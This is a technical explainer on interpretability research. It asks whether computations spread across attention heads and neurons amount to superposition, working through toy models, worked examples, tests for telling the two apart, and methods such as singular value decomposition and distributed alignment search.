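Lawrence Chan, who also wrote *Superposition is not "just" neuron polysemanticity*, objected in a comment on Greenspan and Wynroe's post. Ten answers are more than two heads, but Chan saw no reason to treat each answer as a separate feature that needs its own head. A single head can attend equally to all signal tokens and, for each of them, raise the logits of the four answers that involve it. The answer for a repeated token gets slightly more. The first four rows below are Chan's OV table, and the last row is the head's output for 3 and 4, with half its attention on each:

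| Token | 11 | 12 | 13 | 14 | 22 | 23 | 24 | 33 | 34 | 44 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 3 | 2 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 0 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 3 |
| 3 and 4 | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 | 1.5 |

The right answer, 34, scores 2, and the next-highest answers score 1.5. For 3 and 3, the output is the row for token 3, in which 33 scores 1 higher than any other answer. Multiplying the table by 20 increases these margins from 0.5 and 1 to 10 and 20. Chan notes that the numbers aren't optimal, partly because each pair of equal tokens occurs only half as often as each pair of different ones, but this doesn't affect the argument.

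Chan concluded that the trained model showed neither superposition nor true polysemanticity. Each head represented about half a feature rather than several.

One of the two authors replied that the post was a first attempt at the subject and used the concept of superposition loosely. The author now accepted that polysemanticity, distributed representation and interference are not sufficient for "true" superposition. The author had worked out the same one-head solution on paper before training any networks. But networks with two heads of four or more dimensions still tended toward the opposite orders, and networks with two one-dimensional heads also solved the task perfectly. The post presented the five-dimensional case because its plots were easier to read.

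### Was anything in short supply?

The low rank of the heads explains neither the split nor the opposite orders. The table has four rows, so its rank is at most four, and a five-dimensional head can store all of it without error. Chan had suggested that the network divided the table between its heads partly because a five-dimensional head can only store a table of rank five or less, and that the opposite orders help the heads cancel each other's errors.

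This weakens the case for superposition. The two heads had ten dimensions for a table of rank four, and the network spread the computation across both even though either head could have done the whole computation alone.

One possible reason is that the scheme with opposite orders needs smaller output weights, which take less training to reach. For the right answer to lead by at least 1 on every input, Chan's table has to be doubled, which makes its largest entries 6. In the scheme with opposite orders, each head can add 1 to each answer it supports, so the right answer receives 2 and every other answer at most 1. But its strict preferences require large query and key weights, and neither Chan nor Greenspan and Wynroe tested which effect matters more.

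Two one-dimensional heads, by contrast, can each write only along a single direction, scaled by one number, so the ten answers have to share a two-dimensional space. They can't all have orthogonal directions, and no linear map can recover ten independent features from two numbers.

A softmax can still pick out the right answer, because exactly one of the ten is correct at a time. Anthropic gave a smaller example in its January 2024 update. One neuron represents three mutually exclusive features with the values $x = 1$, 2 and 3, and the three output scores are $x$, $3x-3$ and $5x-8$. The correct feature has the highest score in each case. The scores are 1, 0 and −3 when $x = 1$; 2, 3 and 2 when $x = 2$; and 3, 6 and 7 when $x = 3$.

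The same idea works for ten answers and two heads. Suppose one head attends to the larger signal token and the other to the smaller, and each copies the token's number. These are opposite orders of preference. The pair 3 and 4 then produces the point (4, 3), two 3s produce (3, 3), and every pair has its own point in the plane. If the heads write $s_1$ and $s_2$, and an answer belongs to the point $(p, q)$, its score can be

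$$p\,s_1 + q\,s_2 - \tfrac{1}{2}(p^2+q^2),$$

which is highest for the answer whose point lies closest to $(s_1, s_2)$. For (4, 3), the right answer scores 12.5 and its nearest rivals score 12. Larger weights can again increase the lead as much as desired. This construction requires a fixed bias for each answer, and trained networks may use another method. Greenspan and Wynroe reported that heads with fewer than three dimensions sometimes divided their attention between tokens in a way that was much harder to understand.

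The one-dimensional case is nearer to superposition, since ten alternatives share two dimensions. It resembles the dense code that Olah counts as the extreme case, in which features that never occur together can share all their neurons. But it doesn't need nearly orthogonal directions or features so rare that their overlaps seldom matter. In the construction above, the two heads compute the maximum and the minimum of the signal tokens. These two numbers determine which of the ten answers is correct, and each has its own dimension.

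Chan drew a broader lesson from Anthropic's July result. A network can run an algorithm that isn't basis-aligned without using an approximate algorithm that exploits nearly orthogonal directions or implementing more circuits than its heads could hold separately. In Chan's words, "You might just not understand the algorithm the model is implementing!" Chan suspected that the team had gone wrong by continuing to treat a one-layer attention model as a set of skip-trigrams.

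The lesson is that a computation spread across attention heads isn't necessarily in superposition, which leaves open how common superposition is. Showing that a particular network doesn't need superposition requires finding the exact algorithm, as Anthropic did for its two-head model.

The author who replied to Chan was less impressed by the work in retrospect but thought two observations might carry over to language models. The first is that heads' attention patterns may complement each other so that together the heads attend to everything important. The second is that a head's output can depend on the whole context, because attending to one token implies that tokens the head would attend to more strongly are absent.

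### Finding the name that isn't repeated

Two heads divide the work similarly in indirect object identification, a task from research on language models. For example, the next word after "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to" should be "Mary", the name that occurs only once. Adhikari (2025), in *Emergence of Minimal Circuits for Indirect Object Identification in Attention-Only Transformers*, reduced the task to sequences of two names followed by a repetition of one of them, such as "John Mary John", with a marker at each end. The network has to predict the name that isn't repeated at the final marker. With six names, there are 60 such sequences.

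Adhikari trained one-layer models with an eight-dimensional residual stream and no MLP or normalisation layers. A model with one eight-dimensional head gave each of the two names in the sequence a probability of about 0.5. A model with two four-dimensional heads, which has the same number of parameters, always predicted the right name.

Adhikari describes the first head as additive and the second as contrastive. The additive head attends to the first two names, and its output points mostly along the sum of the directions for the correct and incorrect names. The contrastive head's output points mostly along the difference, correct minus incorrect. Adding the two outputs roughly cancels the incorrect name and amplifies the correct one.

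This description can't be quite complete. A head that wrote exactly the correct name minus the incorrect one would give the correct name a score of 1, the incorrect name −1 and the four absent names 0, so it would solve the task alone, but the one-head model failed. Adhikari also points out that the second head's output has components along the sum and along the correct name.

A simpler division would work. The first head copies the first two names, and the second head attends to the third name and suppresses it. For "John Mary John", the scores are:

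| Component | Mary | John | Each absent name |
|---|---|---|---|
| First head | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Second head | 0 | −1 | 0 |
| Total | 1 | 0 | 0 |

The first head separates the names in the sequence from the absent ones, and the second separates the two names from each other. As in Anthropic's July algorithm, one head predicts and the other cancels. A single head can't do both, because it would have to copy John from one position and suppress John from another. Its OV matrix is linear, so it treats the name the same way at both positions.

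One of Adhikari's tests supports this simpler account. When all six names had the same averaged embedding, so that only their positions differed, the first head attended to the first two names and the second head mostly to the third.

With the normal embeddings, the second head's attention maps show it attending to the third name and to whichever of the first two names is not repeated. This behavior seemed more sophisticated, but in a one-layer model, a name's attention score depends only on that name and its position. For a given first and second name, the ratio of the head's attention to them must therefore be the same whichever of them comes third.

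An average over many sequences can nevertheless create this pattern. Suppose the head's unnormalised attention weights are 9 for John and 1 for Mary, and three times as large at the third position. The normalised weights are then:

| Sequence | First name | Second name | Third name | Name that isn't repeated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Mary John | 0.24 | 0.03 | 0.73 | Mary, 0.03 |
| John Mary Mary | 0.69 | 0.08 | 0.23 | John, 0.69 |

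On average, the name that isn't repeated gets 0.36 and the first occurrence of the repeated name gets 0.16. The ratio between John and Mary is 9 to 1 in both sequences, so the head isn't detecting repetition, although the map would suggest that it is. The averages differ because a repeated name with a high score draws much of the attention to its second occurrence. Finding out whether this happens in Adhikari's model would require checking single sequences.

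The addition and subtraction across heads involve no superposition, since there are two roles and two heads. Within each head, though, six names share four dimensions, so their directions can't all be orthogonal. The same small model may therefore divide work exactly between its heads while using overlapping directions within them.

The division also depended on positional information. Without positional embeddings, accuracy fell to about 70% and the two heads had similar attention patterns. Every training batch contained all 60 sequences, so the full model's perfect accuracy doesn't measure how well it handles unseen names or longer sentences. Adhikari suggests that circuits for the same task in large language models may be more complicated because those models learn many tasks at once.

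### Other networks with the same label

Two later papers also describe attention heads as being in superposition. *In-Context Linear Regression Demystified* (2025) studies a network that has to solve two regression tasks from examples in its input. The straightforward solution uses a positive and a negative head for each task, four in all. A network with three heads learned the same estimator. All three heads contributed to both tasks, and one was positive for the second task and negative for the first.

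The paper calls this superposition, but if the estimator is the same as with four heads, sharing the heads does not reduce accuracy. This arrangement is closer to the pair of heads that handle two Mess3 processes exactly, with one head for even distances and one for odd. The paper studies only three heads and two tasks, and notes that the sharing becomes more complex and entangled with more tasks.

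*Strategy Coopetition Explains the Emergence and Transience of In-Context Learning* (2025) has a stronger argument from capacity. Its network learns skip-trigrams for 12,800 classes with eight heads of eight dimensions each, and each sequence requires comparing only two of the classes. Superposition helps in these conditions, where the features are numerous and sparse and the heads have only 64 dimensions in total to represent them. The paper still offers superposition as a hypothesis with preliminary evidence, and Anthropic's July result is a reason for caution, because the number of trigrams alone doesn't determine how many heads a network needs.

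### Giving each trigram its own head

*Gated Attention Blocks* tried to undo the sharing. It first trained a one-layer network with four heads on five OV-incoherent trigrams. The researchers then switched off heads to find where each trigram was stored, and counted a trigram as belonging to one head if the network still predicted it with any or all of the others removed. By this test, four trigrams each had their own head, and the fifth was spread over all four heads.

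They then trained a replacement layer with eight heads to reproduce the original layer's output. Each head had a gate that multiplied its attention weight for every pair of positions by a number between 0 and 1. A penalty discouraged several heads from opening their gates for the same pair of positions. In the replacement layer, each of the five trigrams had a single head. *Gated Attention Blocks* reports the same result for networks with two heads and three trigrams, and with three heads and four trigrams.

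The method makes the behaviour easier to read, but it can't show whether the original network used superposition. The training rewards one head per trigram, and the new layer has enough heads for that, so the method could produce the same result for a network that used the exact July algorithm. The researchers didn't study in detail whether the new layer works internally like the old one, and they didn't extensively compare it with an ordinary layer of eight heads.

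They also knew the trigrams in advance, which they wouldn't in a language model. Because the penalty applies only to heads that connect the same two positions, it may miss computations like Greenspan and Wynroe's, in which the heads attend to different tokens and the answer depends on both.

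## How can an experiment tell the two apart?

If a researcher looks at heads or neurons one at a time, they seem polysemantic both in a network with a rotated but exact algorithm and in a network with superposition. Five tests can help to separate the two:

| Test | Exact algorithm in a rotated basis | Superposition |
|---|---|---|
| Compare the number of features with the rank of the space that carries them | No more features than dimensions | More features than dimensions |
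| Look for one invertible linear map that recovers all features | Such a map exists | No such map exists |
| Activate more features together | Error stays the same | Error grows |
| Build a solution by hand | An exact solution fits into the available units | Solutions without overlap need more units |
| Widen the model or add heads | Spreading can remain | Spreading shrinks once there is enough room |

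Each of them can give the wrong answer, so a researcher should combine several.

### Four features or eight in four dimensions

Consider four directions in a four-dimensional space:

$$b_1 = \tfrac12(1,1,1,1),\quad b_2 = \tfrac12(1,-1,1,-1),\quad b_3 = \tfrac12(1,1,-1,-1),\quad b_4 = \tfrac12(1,-1,-1,1)$$

The four directions $b_1$ to $b_4$ have length 1 and are at right angles to each other. Each has a dot product of ½ or −½ with every unit vector $a_1$ to $a_4$ along the coordinate axes. A "rotated" network stores four features along the $b$ directions, so every coordinate responds to all four features. A "packed" network stores eight features, four along the $b$ directions and four along the coordinate axes.

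Both networks use all four dimensions, so the rank is the same in both. Only the number of features differs, and an experimenter has to get that number from knowledge of the task or from another method. Shi and colleagues count only features that a decoder can recover to a stated accuracy, because a network can assign a direction to a feature without keeping the feature's value readable.

The count can also be too high because features depend on each other. In Shai and colleagues' experiment, for example, the three state probabilities of each process need only two dimensions because they sum to one.

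For the linear map, suppose $b_1$ and $b_3$ are present at strength 1 in the rotated network. The stored vector is $(1, 1, 0, 0)$, and its dot products with the four directions are 1, 0, 1 and 0. The matrix whose rows are these directions therefore recovers all four features, at any strengths and in any combination.

In the packed network, an invertible map has only four outputs for eight features, and a map with eight outputs would still have rank four at most. If the features are independent and have equal variance, a bound that Shi and colleagues review implies that no linear map can capture more than half of their total variance, however sparse they are.

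The test should check whether the map recovers the features' actual values on inputs where several of them vary at once. Yes-or-no probes on sparse data would miss the superposition. If only one of the eight features is present, at strength 1, its own direction gives a reading of 1 and every other direction gives at most ½, so all eight probes would succeed with a threshold of 0.75.

The opposite error is to infer from overlapping directions that there are more features than dimensions. Two features in a plane along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$ have a dot product of 0.6, so reading each along its own direction produces strong interference. But the readout vectors $(1, -0.75)$ and $(0, 1.25)$ recover both features exactly.

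Low interference does not show that training found an efficient arrangement, because random directions can have it too. The squared lower bound on the overlap of unit vectors is also a lower bound on the mean squared interference of any linear readout, relative to the strength of the correct signal. For eight features in four dimensions, this minimum is 1/7, and the packed network reaches it. *Near-Floor Geometry Is Generic* (Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó, 2026) found that random directions also come within 0.05% of the minimum for their size. All 40 published matrices of learned directions measured in the paper were further from the minimum than random ones, by up to 20%. Most came from sparse autoencoders, which rewrite a network's activity as a sum of a few directions from a large learned list.

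Activating several features at once shows the difference between the two networks most clearly. The rotated network makes no error for any combination. In the packed network, the readings along the eight directions are:

| Features present | Stored vector | Readings for $a_1$ to $a_4$ | Readings for $b_1$ to $b_4$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| $a_1$ | (1, 0, 0, 0) | 1, 0, 0, 0 | ½, ½, ½, ½ |
| $a_1$ and $a_2$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |
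| $b_1$ and $b_3$ | (1, 1, 0, 0) | 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1, 0, 1, 0 |

The last two rows contain the same vector, so no decoder can tell the two pairs apart. The threshold of 0.75 gives the right answer for all eight single features but for only 10 of the 28 possible pairs. For features of strength 1, the squared errors of the eight readings add up to the number of features present.

This may be hard to see in ordinary data. If each feature is present independently 1% of the time, two or more occur together on only 0.27% of inputs. The researcher has to construct inputs where they do, and these may be unlike anything in the training data.

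Error can then grow for reasons other than interference. Chan's multiplication network, for example, fails on numbers outside the range its neurons cover, although it has no superposition. An attention head's weights sum to 1, so more relevant tokens leave less weight for each. The effects of interference can be predicted more specifically, because the dot products determine which readings change and by how much. Adding $a_2$ should raise the readings for $b_1$ and $b_3$ by ½ and lower those for $b_2$ and $b_4$ by ½.

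Nor does perfect accuracy rule out superposition, as the error-free construction by Adler and Shavit shows.

### Building a solution by hand and adding room

A hand-built solution can show that a network had no need for superposition. Chan showed this with a single head for Greenspan and Wynroe's ten answers, and Anthropic showed it with two heads for many skip-trigrams. But the trained network may work differently, and Greenspan and Wynroe's used both of its heads. To show that a trained network uses the hand-built algorithm, a researcher has to compare the two solutions' weights, errors and responses to interventions.

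Failing to find an exact solution is weak evidence that none exists, because somebody else may find one. Ruling one out requires a lower bound, such as the one on the number of heads needed to compute parity.

Widening the network tests whether a lack of room causes the overlap. Shi and colleagues describe such an experiment by Stevinson and colleagues on small classifiers vulnerable to adversarial attacks, which are tiny input changes designed to cause a mistake. When the width equalled the number of classes, the learned directions became orthogonal and none of 1,000 attacks succeeded.

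Units can stay polysemantic even when a network has at least as many neurons as features. Lecomte and colleagues found that random starting weights can assign several features to the same neuron in such networks, and that regularisation or noise during training can preserve this arrangement.

Spreading can also disappear even if there was no superposition, for instance if a third head takes over one of the two Mess3 processes that two heads had shared exactly. A language model might also use extra width to represent additional features, leaving the space as crowded as before.

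### One hundred functions from fifty neurons

The best example of these tests in practice studies neurons rather than attention heads. *Interpretability in Parameter Space* (Braun, Bushnaq et al., 2025) introduced a network with 50 ReLU neurons and 100 inputs. Each input is usually zero and otherwise a random number between −1 and 1. A fixed random matrix $W_E$ gives each input its own direction in a 1,000-dimensional residual stream. The neurons read from this stream and add their results to it, and the transpose of $W_E$ reads out 100 outputs. The target output for each input $x_i$ is $x_i + \text{ReLU}(x_i)$. Since the stream already contains $x_i$, the neurons seem to need to add only $\text{ReLU}(x_i)$.

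A naive solution gives 50 inputs one neuron each and ignores the others. When an ignored input is present, its average squared error is

$$\frac12\int_0^1 x^2\,dx = \frac16,$$

so the average over all 100 inputs is 1/12, or 0.083. The trained network reached about 0.06. It also treated all inputs alike, with several neurons contributing to each. It appeared to compute 100 functions with 50 neurons.

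*Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition* identified a problem with the target. The 100 random directions overlap slightly, so $W_E^T W_E$ is not exactly the identity matrix $I$. If we call the difference $M = I - W_E^T W_E$, the network's output is

$$(I - M)\,x + W_{out}\,\text{ReLU}(W_{in}\,x).$$

The neurons must therefore produce $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ to reach the target. The matrix $M$ mixes other inputs into each output, with typical weights of about $1/\sqrt{1000} = 0.03$. For instance, if the directions of inputs 3 and 7 have a dot product of 0.03, input 7 at strength 1 adds 0.03 to output 3, which the neurons have to subtract.

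The researchers could therefore train the same 50 neurons directly on $\text{ReLU}(x) + Mx$ with any choice of $M$. With $M = 0$, the network no longer beat the naive loss on sparse inputs. With a random $M$, it beat the naive loss again, and a symmetric random $M$ reproduced the original results almost exactly. The loss fell as the standard deviation of the entries of $M$ increased to about 0.03, then rose as it increased further.

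The mixing might still have helped only during training, by guiding the network to a superposed solution it couldn't otherwise find. To check this, the researchers trained a network with mixing and then continued training without it. The loss immediately returned to the naive level, which it shouldn't have done if the network had learned to compute all 100 functions.

The weights also suggested that the network relied on $M$. The neurons read and wrote mostly within a 50-dimensional space, spanned by the combinations of inputs that $I + M$ amplifies most. The researchers then built weights by hand from a factorisation of $M$ alone. These beat the naive loss for a range of mixing strengths but did worse than the trained network.

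A short calculation makes the result less surprising. Suppose only one input is present, with a positive strength $t$. The neurons have no biases, so the output is $t$ times a fixed vector. Everything passes through 50 neurons, so the 100 vectors for the 100 inputs form a matrix of rank at most 50. Without mixing, this matrix should be the identity, but any matrix of rank at most 50 differs from the 100 by 100 identity by a total squared error of at least 50. So when inputs come one at a time, no arrangement of the neurons can get the error below 0.083, with or without superposition.

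With mixing, the matrix should be $I + M$, which amplifies some combinations of inputs and shrinks others. The network can now gain by keeping the 50 largest combinations and dropping the rest. For a symmetric random $M$ with standard deviation $\sigma$, the loss is then roughly

$$\tfrac16\left(\tfrac12 - 8.5\,\sigma + 150\,\sigma^2\right).$$

This estimate assumes that the network outputs nothing for negative inputs, and it ignores that ReLU neurons can't have negative activity. Its minimum is 0.063 at $\sigma = 0.028$, close to the values in the experiments.

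Testing the networks with more inputs active at once would have been misleading here. Networks trained on sparse inputs did worse under that test, as expected from interference, even though their advantage came from the mixing. Braun and colleagues had evaluated each network only at the sparsity it was trained on.

The "probably" in the study's title is appropriate. Shi and colleagues note that the curves come from single training runs without error bars, and the researchers did not fully work out the trained network's mechanism. The naive loss of 0.083 is also strictly valid only without mixing, so it isn't an exact baseline for the networks that achieve a lower loss.

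Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also built solutions by hand to test their network. After training with a fourth-power loss and no mixing, this network does share its neurons among all 100 functions. Each input has strong positive weights, averaging 0.34, to a small set of neurons and weights near −0.02 to the rest. The researchers kept these sets but replaced all the weights with a description that has only three adjustable numbers, which raised the loss to 1.13 times the trained network's. Randomly chosen sets gave 1.9 times the trained network's loss, but this fell to 1.12 times when the researchers assigned equally many inputs to every neuron and reduced the overlaps between the sets. The exact choice of sets therefore hardly matters if the inputs are spread evenly and the overlaps are small, as one would expect if the network relies on small overlaps.

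The choice of loss had a similarly large effect in 400 small networks that Borobia and colleagues trained. With squared error, even the best linear readout had 19 to 32 times the minimum interference, compared with 1.0002 times the minimum with fourth-power error.

### What counts as one feature?

Braun and colleagues' task has a fixed set of 100 functions. Nobody has a list of the functions a language model computes, so the number of features depends on how the researcher divides up what the network represents.

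Suppose a network stores "warm" along the positive half of an axis and "cold" along the negative half, and three other axes hold similar pairs. If we count warm and cold as separate on–off features, and do the same for the other pairs, the network has eight features in four dimensions, which looks like superposition. We could also treat each pair as one signed quantity, such as temperature, so that the network has four quantities, each with its own axis. If opposites such as warm and cold never occur together, this second description is exact and there is no interference.

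If the same axis instead holds "French" and "plural", the two can occur together, and then they cancel and the network loses both. This is superposition, even though the weights may be identical to those for warm and cold and only the data differ. Looking for a linear map also fails to distinguish the two cases, because no linear map can recover the on–off features in either one. "Warm" is the positive part of a coordinate, so recovering it takes a nonlinearity such as ReLU to cut off the negative part.

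Counting the wrong units as features can therefore make an exact algorithm look as if it holds more features than it has room for. This happens if we count each number as a feature in addition modulo 113, or each skip-trigram as a feature in Anthropic's two-head model.

Language models contain similar cases. Shi and colleagues recount that Engels and colleagues found the months arranged in a circle in several models. The circle could be a single circular quantity with two coordinates, or twelve correlated features squeezed into two dimensions, which Prieto and colleagues showed can also produce a circle. In two models, replacing just the circular part of a layer's activity had most of the effect of replacing all of it. This suggests that the circle contains the relevant information, but doesn't show how many features it consists of.

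One reply is that the choice of features isn't arbitrary, because some descriptions are shorter than others. Suppose every input to the packed network contains one of its eight features, and each number takes 8 bits to write down. Listing the four coordinates takes 32 bits per input, while naming the feature and giving its strength takes 3 + 8 = 11 bits. Listing the eight directions takes another 256 bits, but only once, so the description with eight features is shorter overall for 13 or more inputs.

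If the inputs are instead arbitrary points in the four-dimensional space, describing a typical one requires four of the eight features. Specifying which four takes about 6 bits and specifying their strengths takes 32, so the plain coordinates are shorter. Description length can therefore favour either answer, depending on how sparse the data are.

Braun and colleagues apply this principle to a network's weights. They argue that a neuron-by-neuron description would be perfectly accurate, but unnecessarily long and made of polysemantic parts. They look instead for simple parts that add up to the original weights, with only a few needed for each input.

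However, sparsity alone can select the wrong features. Suppose 10% of words start with S but are not "short", and another 5% are the word "short". With one feature for "starts with S" and one for "short", the average number of active features per word is $0.10 + 2 \times 0.05 = 0.20$. If the "short" feature also encodes the initial S, the first feature can be inactive on "short", and the average falls to 0.15 while reconstruction remains perfect. Shi and colleagues review a proof by Chanin and colleagues that this can happen even when the two original directions are orthogonal. The result is a feature for "starts with S, except in the word 'short'", which few people would consider natural.

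Sparsity can also inflate the count. In an example by Makelov and colleagues, the data come from two round clusters in 100 dimensions. A list of 1,000 randomly constructed directions achieved a better combination of accuracy and sparsity than the best list of two. Counting those directions as features would give ten times as many features as dimensions, although the data have only two clusters. Description length also includes the list of directions, but the list is counted only once, so it matters little for a large dataset. The result also depends on the precision of the numbers and on which data the researcher includes.

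Interventions can sometimes distinguish descriptions that fit the data equally well. If Anthropic's two heads jointly stored skip-trigrams, switching off one head should mainly weaken those trigrams. If instead one head predicts the completion and the other cancels it unless token 0 is present, switching off the cancelling head should make the network predict the completion even when token 0 is absent.

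## How are computations spread over heads found from activations?

In Anthropic's toy model, the researchers know the task, so they can predict what switching off a head should do under each candidate algorithm. In a language model, they first have to find the directions along which the heads work. Several methods search for them, mostly by recording the network's activations, the vectors it computes while processing text:

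| Method | What the researcher supplies | What the method returns |
|---|---|---|
| Singular value decomposition | A head's QK or OV matrix | Matched pairs of directions, at right angles to the other pairs |
| Distributed alignment search | A proposed algorithm and pairs of inputs | A subspace for each variable of the algorithm |
| Sparse autoencoder | The outputs of all heads in a layer | A long list of directions, few of them active at once |
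| Multi-token transcoder | A layer's inputs, outputs and attention patterns | Features that each combine the patterns of several heads |
| Low-rank sparse attention | A layer's inputs and outputs | Thousands of small heads, few of them active at once |
| QK attribution | Features from another method | The pairs of features behind an attention score |

Most of these methods can show that several heads share a computation. Showing superposition is harder, because the number of features the methods return depends largely on how the researcher sets them up.

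### The singular vectors of a head

Singular value decomposition writes a matrix as a sum of rank-one pieces. For a head's QK matrix, this also splits the attention score into separate terms:

$$W_{QK} = \sum_k \sigma_k\, u_k v_k^T, \qquad x_i^T W_{QK}\, x_j = \sum_k \sigma_k\,(x_i \cdot u_k)(v_k \cdot x_j)$$

The vectors $u_k$ are orthonormal, as are the $v_k$, and the singular values $\sigma_k$ are positive. A term can be large only if the current token has a component along $u_k$ and the other token has one along $v_k$. A 64-dimensional head has at most 64 terms. The same decomposition of the OV matrix gives the directions the head reads from and writes to.

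The result depends on how the network divides the computation between heads, though not on how it divides $W_{QK}$ between queries and keys. In the earlier example, two rank-one heads can read either one coordinate each or the sum and the difference of the coordinates. Decomposing each head separately gives different directions for these two networks. Decomposing the sum of the two OV matrices gives the sum and the difference in both cases, but adding the matrices makes sense only because the two heads have the same attention pattern.

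Singular vectors don't have to correspond to anything meaningful. Franco, Loughridge and Crovella (2026) studied when they do in *Singular Vectors of Attention Heads Align with Features*. They trained a small network to store 20 features in 10 dimensions, together with a head that should attend from tokens containing one particular feature to tokens containing another. After training, the head's QK matrix had one large singular value, whose two singular vectors pointed along the two features.

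They also proved that if only one pair of features matters, the ideal QK matrix has rank one. Its singular vector $u$ is proportional to $\Sigma^{-1}x$, where $x$ is the direction of the relevant feature and $\Sigma$ is the sum of $x_m x_m^T$ over all features. If the features are spread evenly in all directions, $u$ points exactly along $x$, but otherwise it tilts away. For two features along $(1, 0)$ and $(0.6, 0.8)$, the formula for the first feature gives $(1, -0.75)$, the same interference-free readout vector as before. This vector detects the feature perfectly but points 37 degrees away from it.

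In a larger version with 100 features in 50 dimensions, the head had to respond to 20 pairs, and each pair got its own singular vectors. The pairs had different target strengths, which helps separate them, because if two singular values are equal, any rotation of their vectors gives an equally valid decomposition.

Nobody knows the true feature directions in a language model, so Franco and colleagues tested whether a few terms account for most of the attention to a token, as they should if singular vectors line up with features. They used Pythia-160M on a prompt that requires finding the name that isn't repeated, and studied heads that earlier research had linked to the task. One to four singular vectors were typically enough to explain how far a token's score exceeded the average score of the others. When they randomly rotated the singular vectors, the pattern disappeared. The largest terms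 often belonged to some of the smallest singular values, so a few dominant singular values can't explain the result.

This study examines one head at a time, so it doesn't show how several heads divide features among themselves. In a five-dimensional head with up to ten relevant pairs of features, when the pairs outnumbered the dimensions, those with the highest target scores kept their own singular vectors. The rest shared the vector with the smallest singular value, so the head could confuse features from different pairs. Singular value decomposition can't separate these features because it returns no more directions than the rank of the matrix.

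### Searching for a subspace with interventions

Researchers can test whether a network uses a particular algorithm with an interchange intervention, also called activation patching. They run the network on one input but replace some of its activations with the values they have on another input. If those activations store a variable of the algorithm, the output should change as it would if that variable changed in the algorithm.

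Geiger, Wu and colleagues (2023), in *Finding Alignments Between Interpretable Causal Variables and Distributed Neural Representations*, give an example in which this test fails in the standard basis. A network computes the AND of two bits from the hidden values

$$h_1 = 0.94\,x_1 - 0.34\,x_2, \qquad h_2 = 0.34\,x_1 + 0.94\,x_2,$$

and answers "true" if $h_1 + h_2$ exceeds 1.8. It is right on all four inputs. Suppose the input is $(0, 1)$ and we want to replace the first bit with the one from $(1, 1)$. The answer should become "true". Swapping $h_1$ gives $0.60 + 0.94 = 1.54$, so the network still answers "false". But the hidden values are just the two bits rotated by 20 degrees. If we rotate them back, swap the first coordinate and rotate again, we get $0.60 + 1.28 = 1.88$ and the right answer.

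Distributed alignment search finds such a rotation by gradient descent. It adjusts the rotation until swapping a few of the new coordinates changes the network's outputs as the proposed algorithm predicts. The score is the share of swaps that produce the predicted output. In Geiger and colleagues' version, the researcher chooses the size of the subspace. *Interpretability at Scale* (2023) describes a version that learns the size, and applies that version to the language model Alpaca. If the search covers the outputs of all heads in a layer, the subspace can be spread across several heads.

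In one experiment, a small network received four items and had to output whether the statements "the first two are equal" and "the last two are equal" were both true or both false. The search found subspaces for the two statements with a score of 100%. In a language model that classified whether one sentence implies another, the search also found a subspace, again with a score of 100%, for whether one word implies another, as "dog" implies "mammal". But this subspace could be split into one part for each word. It stored the identities of the two words, and a later layer could work out the relation from them. A perfect score therefore shows that a subspace contains enough information to determine a variable, but not that the network has already computed it.

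Makelov, Lange and Nanda (2023), in *Is This the Subspace You Are Looking for?*, raised a stronger objection. Their toy network turns an input $x$ into the hidden values $(x, 0, x)$ and outputs $2h_2 + h_3$, which equals $x$. The first value doesn't affect the output, the second is always zero, and the third carries the information. Suppose we run the network on the input 1 and swap in the component along $(0.71, 0.71, 0)$ from a run with the input 5. The hidden values change from $(1, 0, 1)$ to $(3, 2, 1)$, and the output becomes $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The swap works by activating $h_2$, which the network itself never activates, yet it seems to have found where the network stores its input.

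Makelov and colleagues studied GPT-2 Small on the task of predicting the name that isn't repeated. They searched an MLP layer for a direction that stores whether this name comes first or second. Swapping activity along this direction reduced the correct name's lead in the logits by 47% on average, although swapping the whole layer's activity didn't reduce it at all. The layer has 3,072 neurons and writes to a 768-dimensional stream, so at least 2,304 dimensions of its activity have no effect on later layers. When they removed the part of the direction that lies in these dimensions, the reduction fell to 13.5%. Swapping along a direction in the residual stream reduced the lead by 141%, which reverses the model's preference on average, and still reduced it by 128% after they removed the corresponding part of that direction.

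The developers of the search argue in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (Wu, Geiger and colleagues, 2024) that this test also rejects correct directions. In the toy network, the part of $(0, 0, 1)$ that can affect the output is $(0, 0.4, 0.2)$. By their calculation, swapping along it changes the output from 1 to 1.8 instead of 5. But they use the vector at its reduced length. If we rescale it to length 1, as swapping a whole one-dimensional subspace requires, the output is 5. The misleading direction then also gives 5, because only one direction can affect the output of a network with a single output. The toy network therefore can't show whether the test works.

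Wu and colleagues also consider the evidence from GPT-2 weak. Swaps in the MLP layer changed the predicted name in at most 4.2% of cases, compared with scores of about 85% in the work on Alpaca, so in their view the search had found nothing. Makelov and colleagues had argued that several components often contribute to the same signal. If so, a swap in one component that removes half the lead would matter even if it rarely changes the prediction by itself.

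The two groups also disagree about what makes a direction misleading. Makelov and colleagues acknowledge that rotating the toy network's hidden layer puts the misleading direction in the place of $h_3$, so the distinction is artificial there. In GPT-2, such a rotation would have to mix MLP neurons with the residual stream. Wu and colleagues see the swaps as discoveries about distributed representations, whether or not the network normally uses them.

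The same problem can arise with attention heads that cancel each other, as in Anthropic's two-head algorithm for skip-trigrams. Swapping activity in only one head breaks the cancellation and can have a large effect, even when the two heads together contribute nothing. Researchers should therefore also swap both heads together.

The search becomes less informative when the map from activations to variables can be more complex than a rotation. *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* (2025) proves that, with arbitrarily complex maps, nearly any network can be matched to any algorithm. In its experiments, flexible maps matched an algorithm almost perfectly even in networks that couldn't do the task. The paper suggests checking whether a map still works on data that the search didn't use.

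Even a reliable result doesn't demonstrate superposition, because the search assigns orthogonal subspaces to the variables of one algorithm, and orthogonal subspaces can't take up more dimensions in total than the activations have. Separate searches could return overlapping directions, but overlap alone isn't enough to establish superposition.

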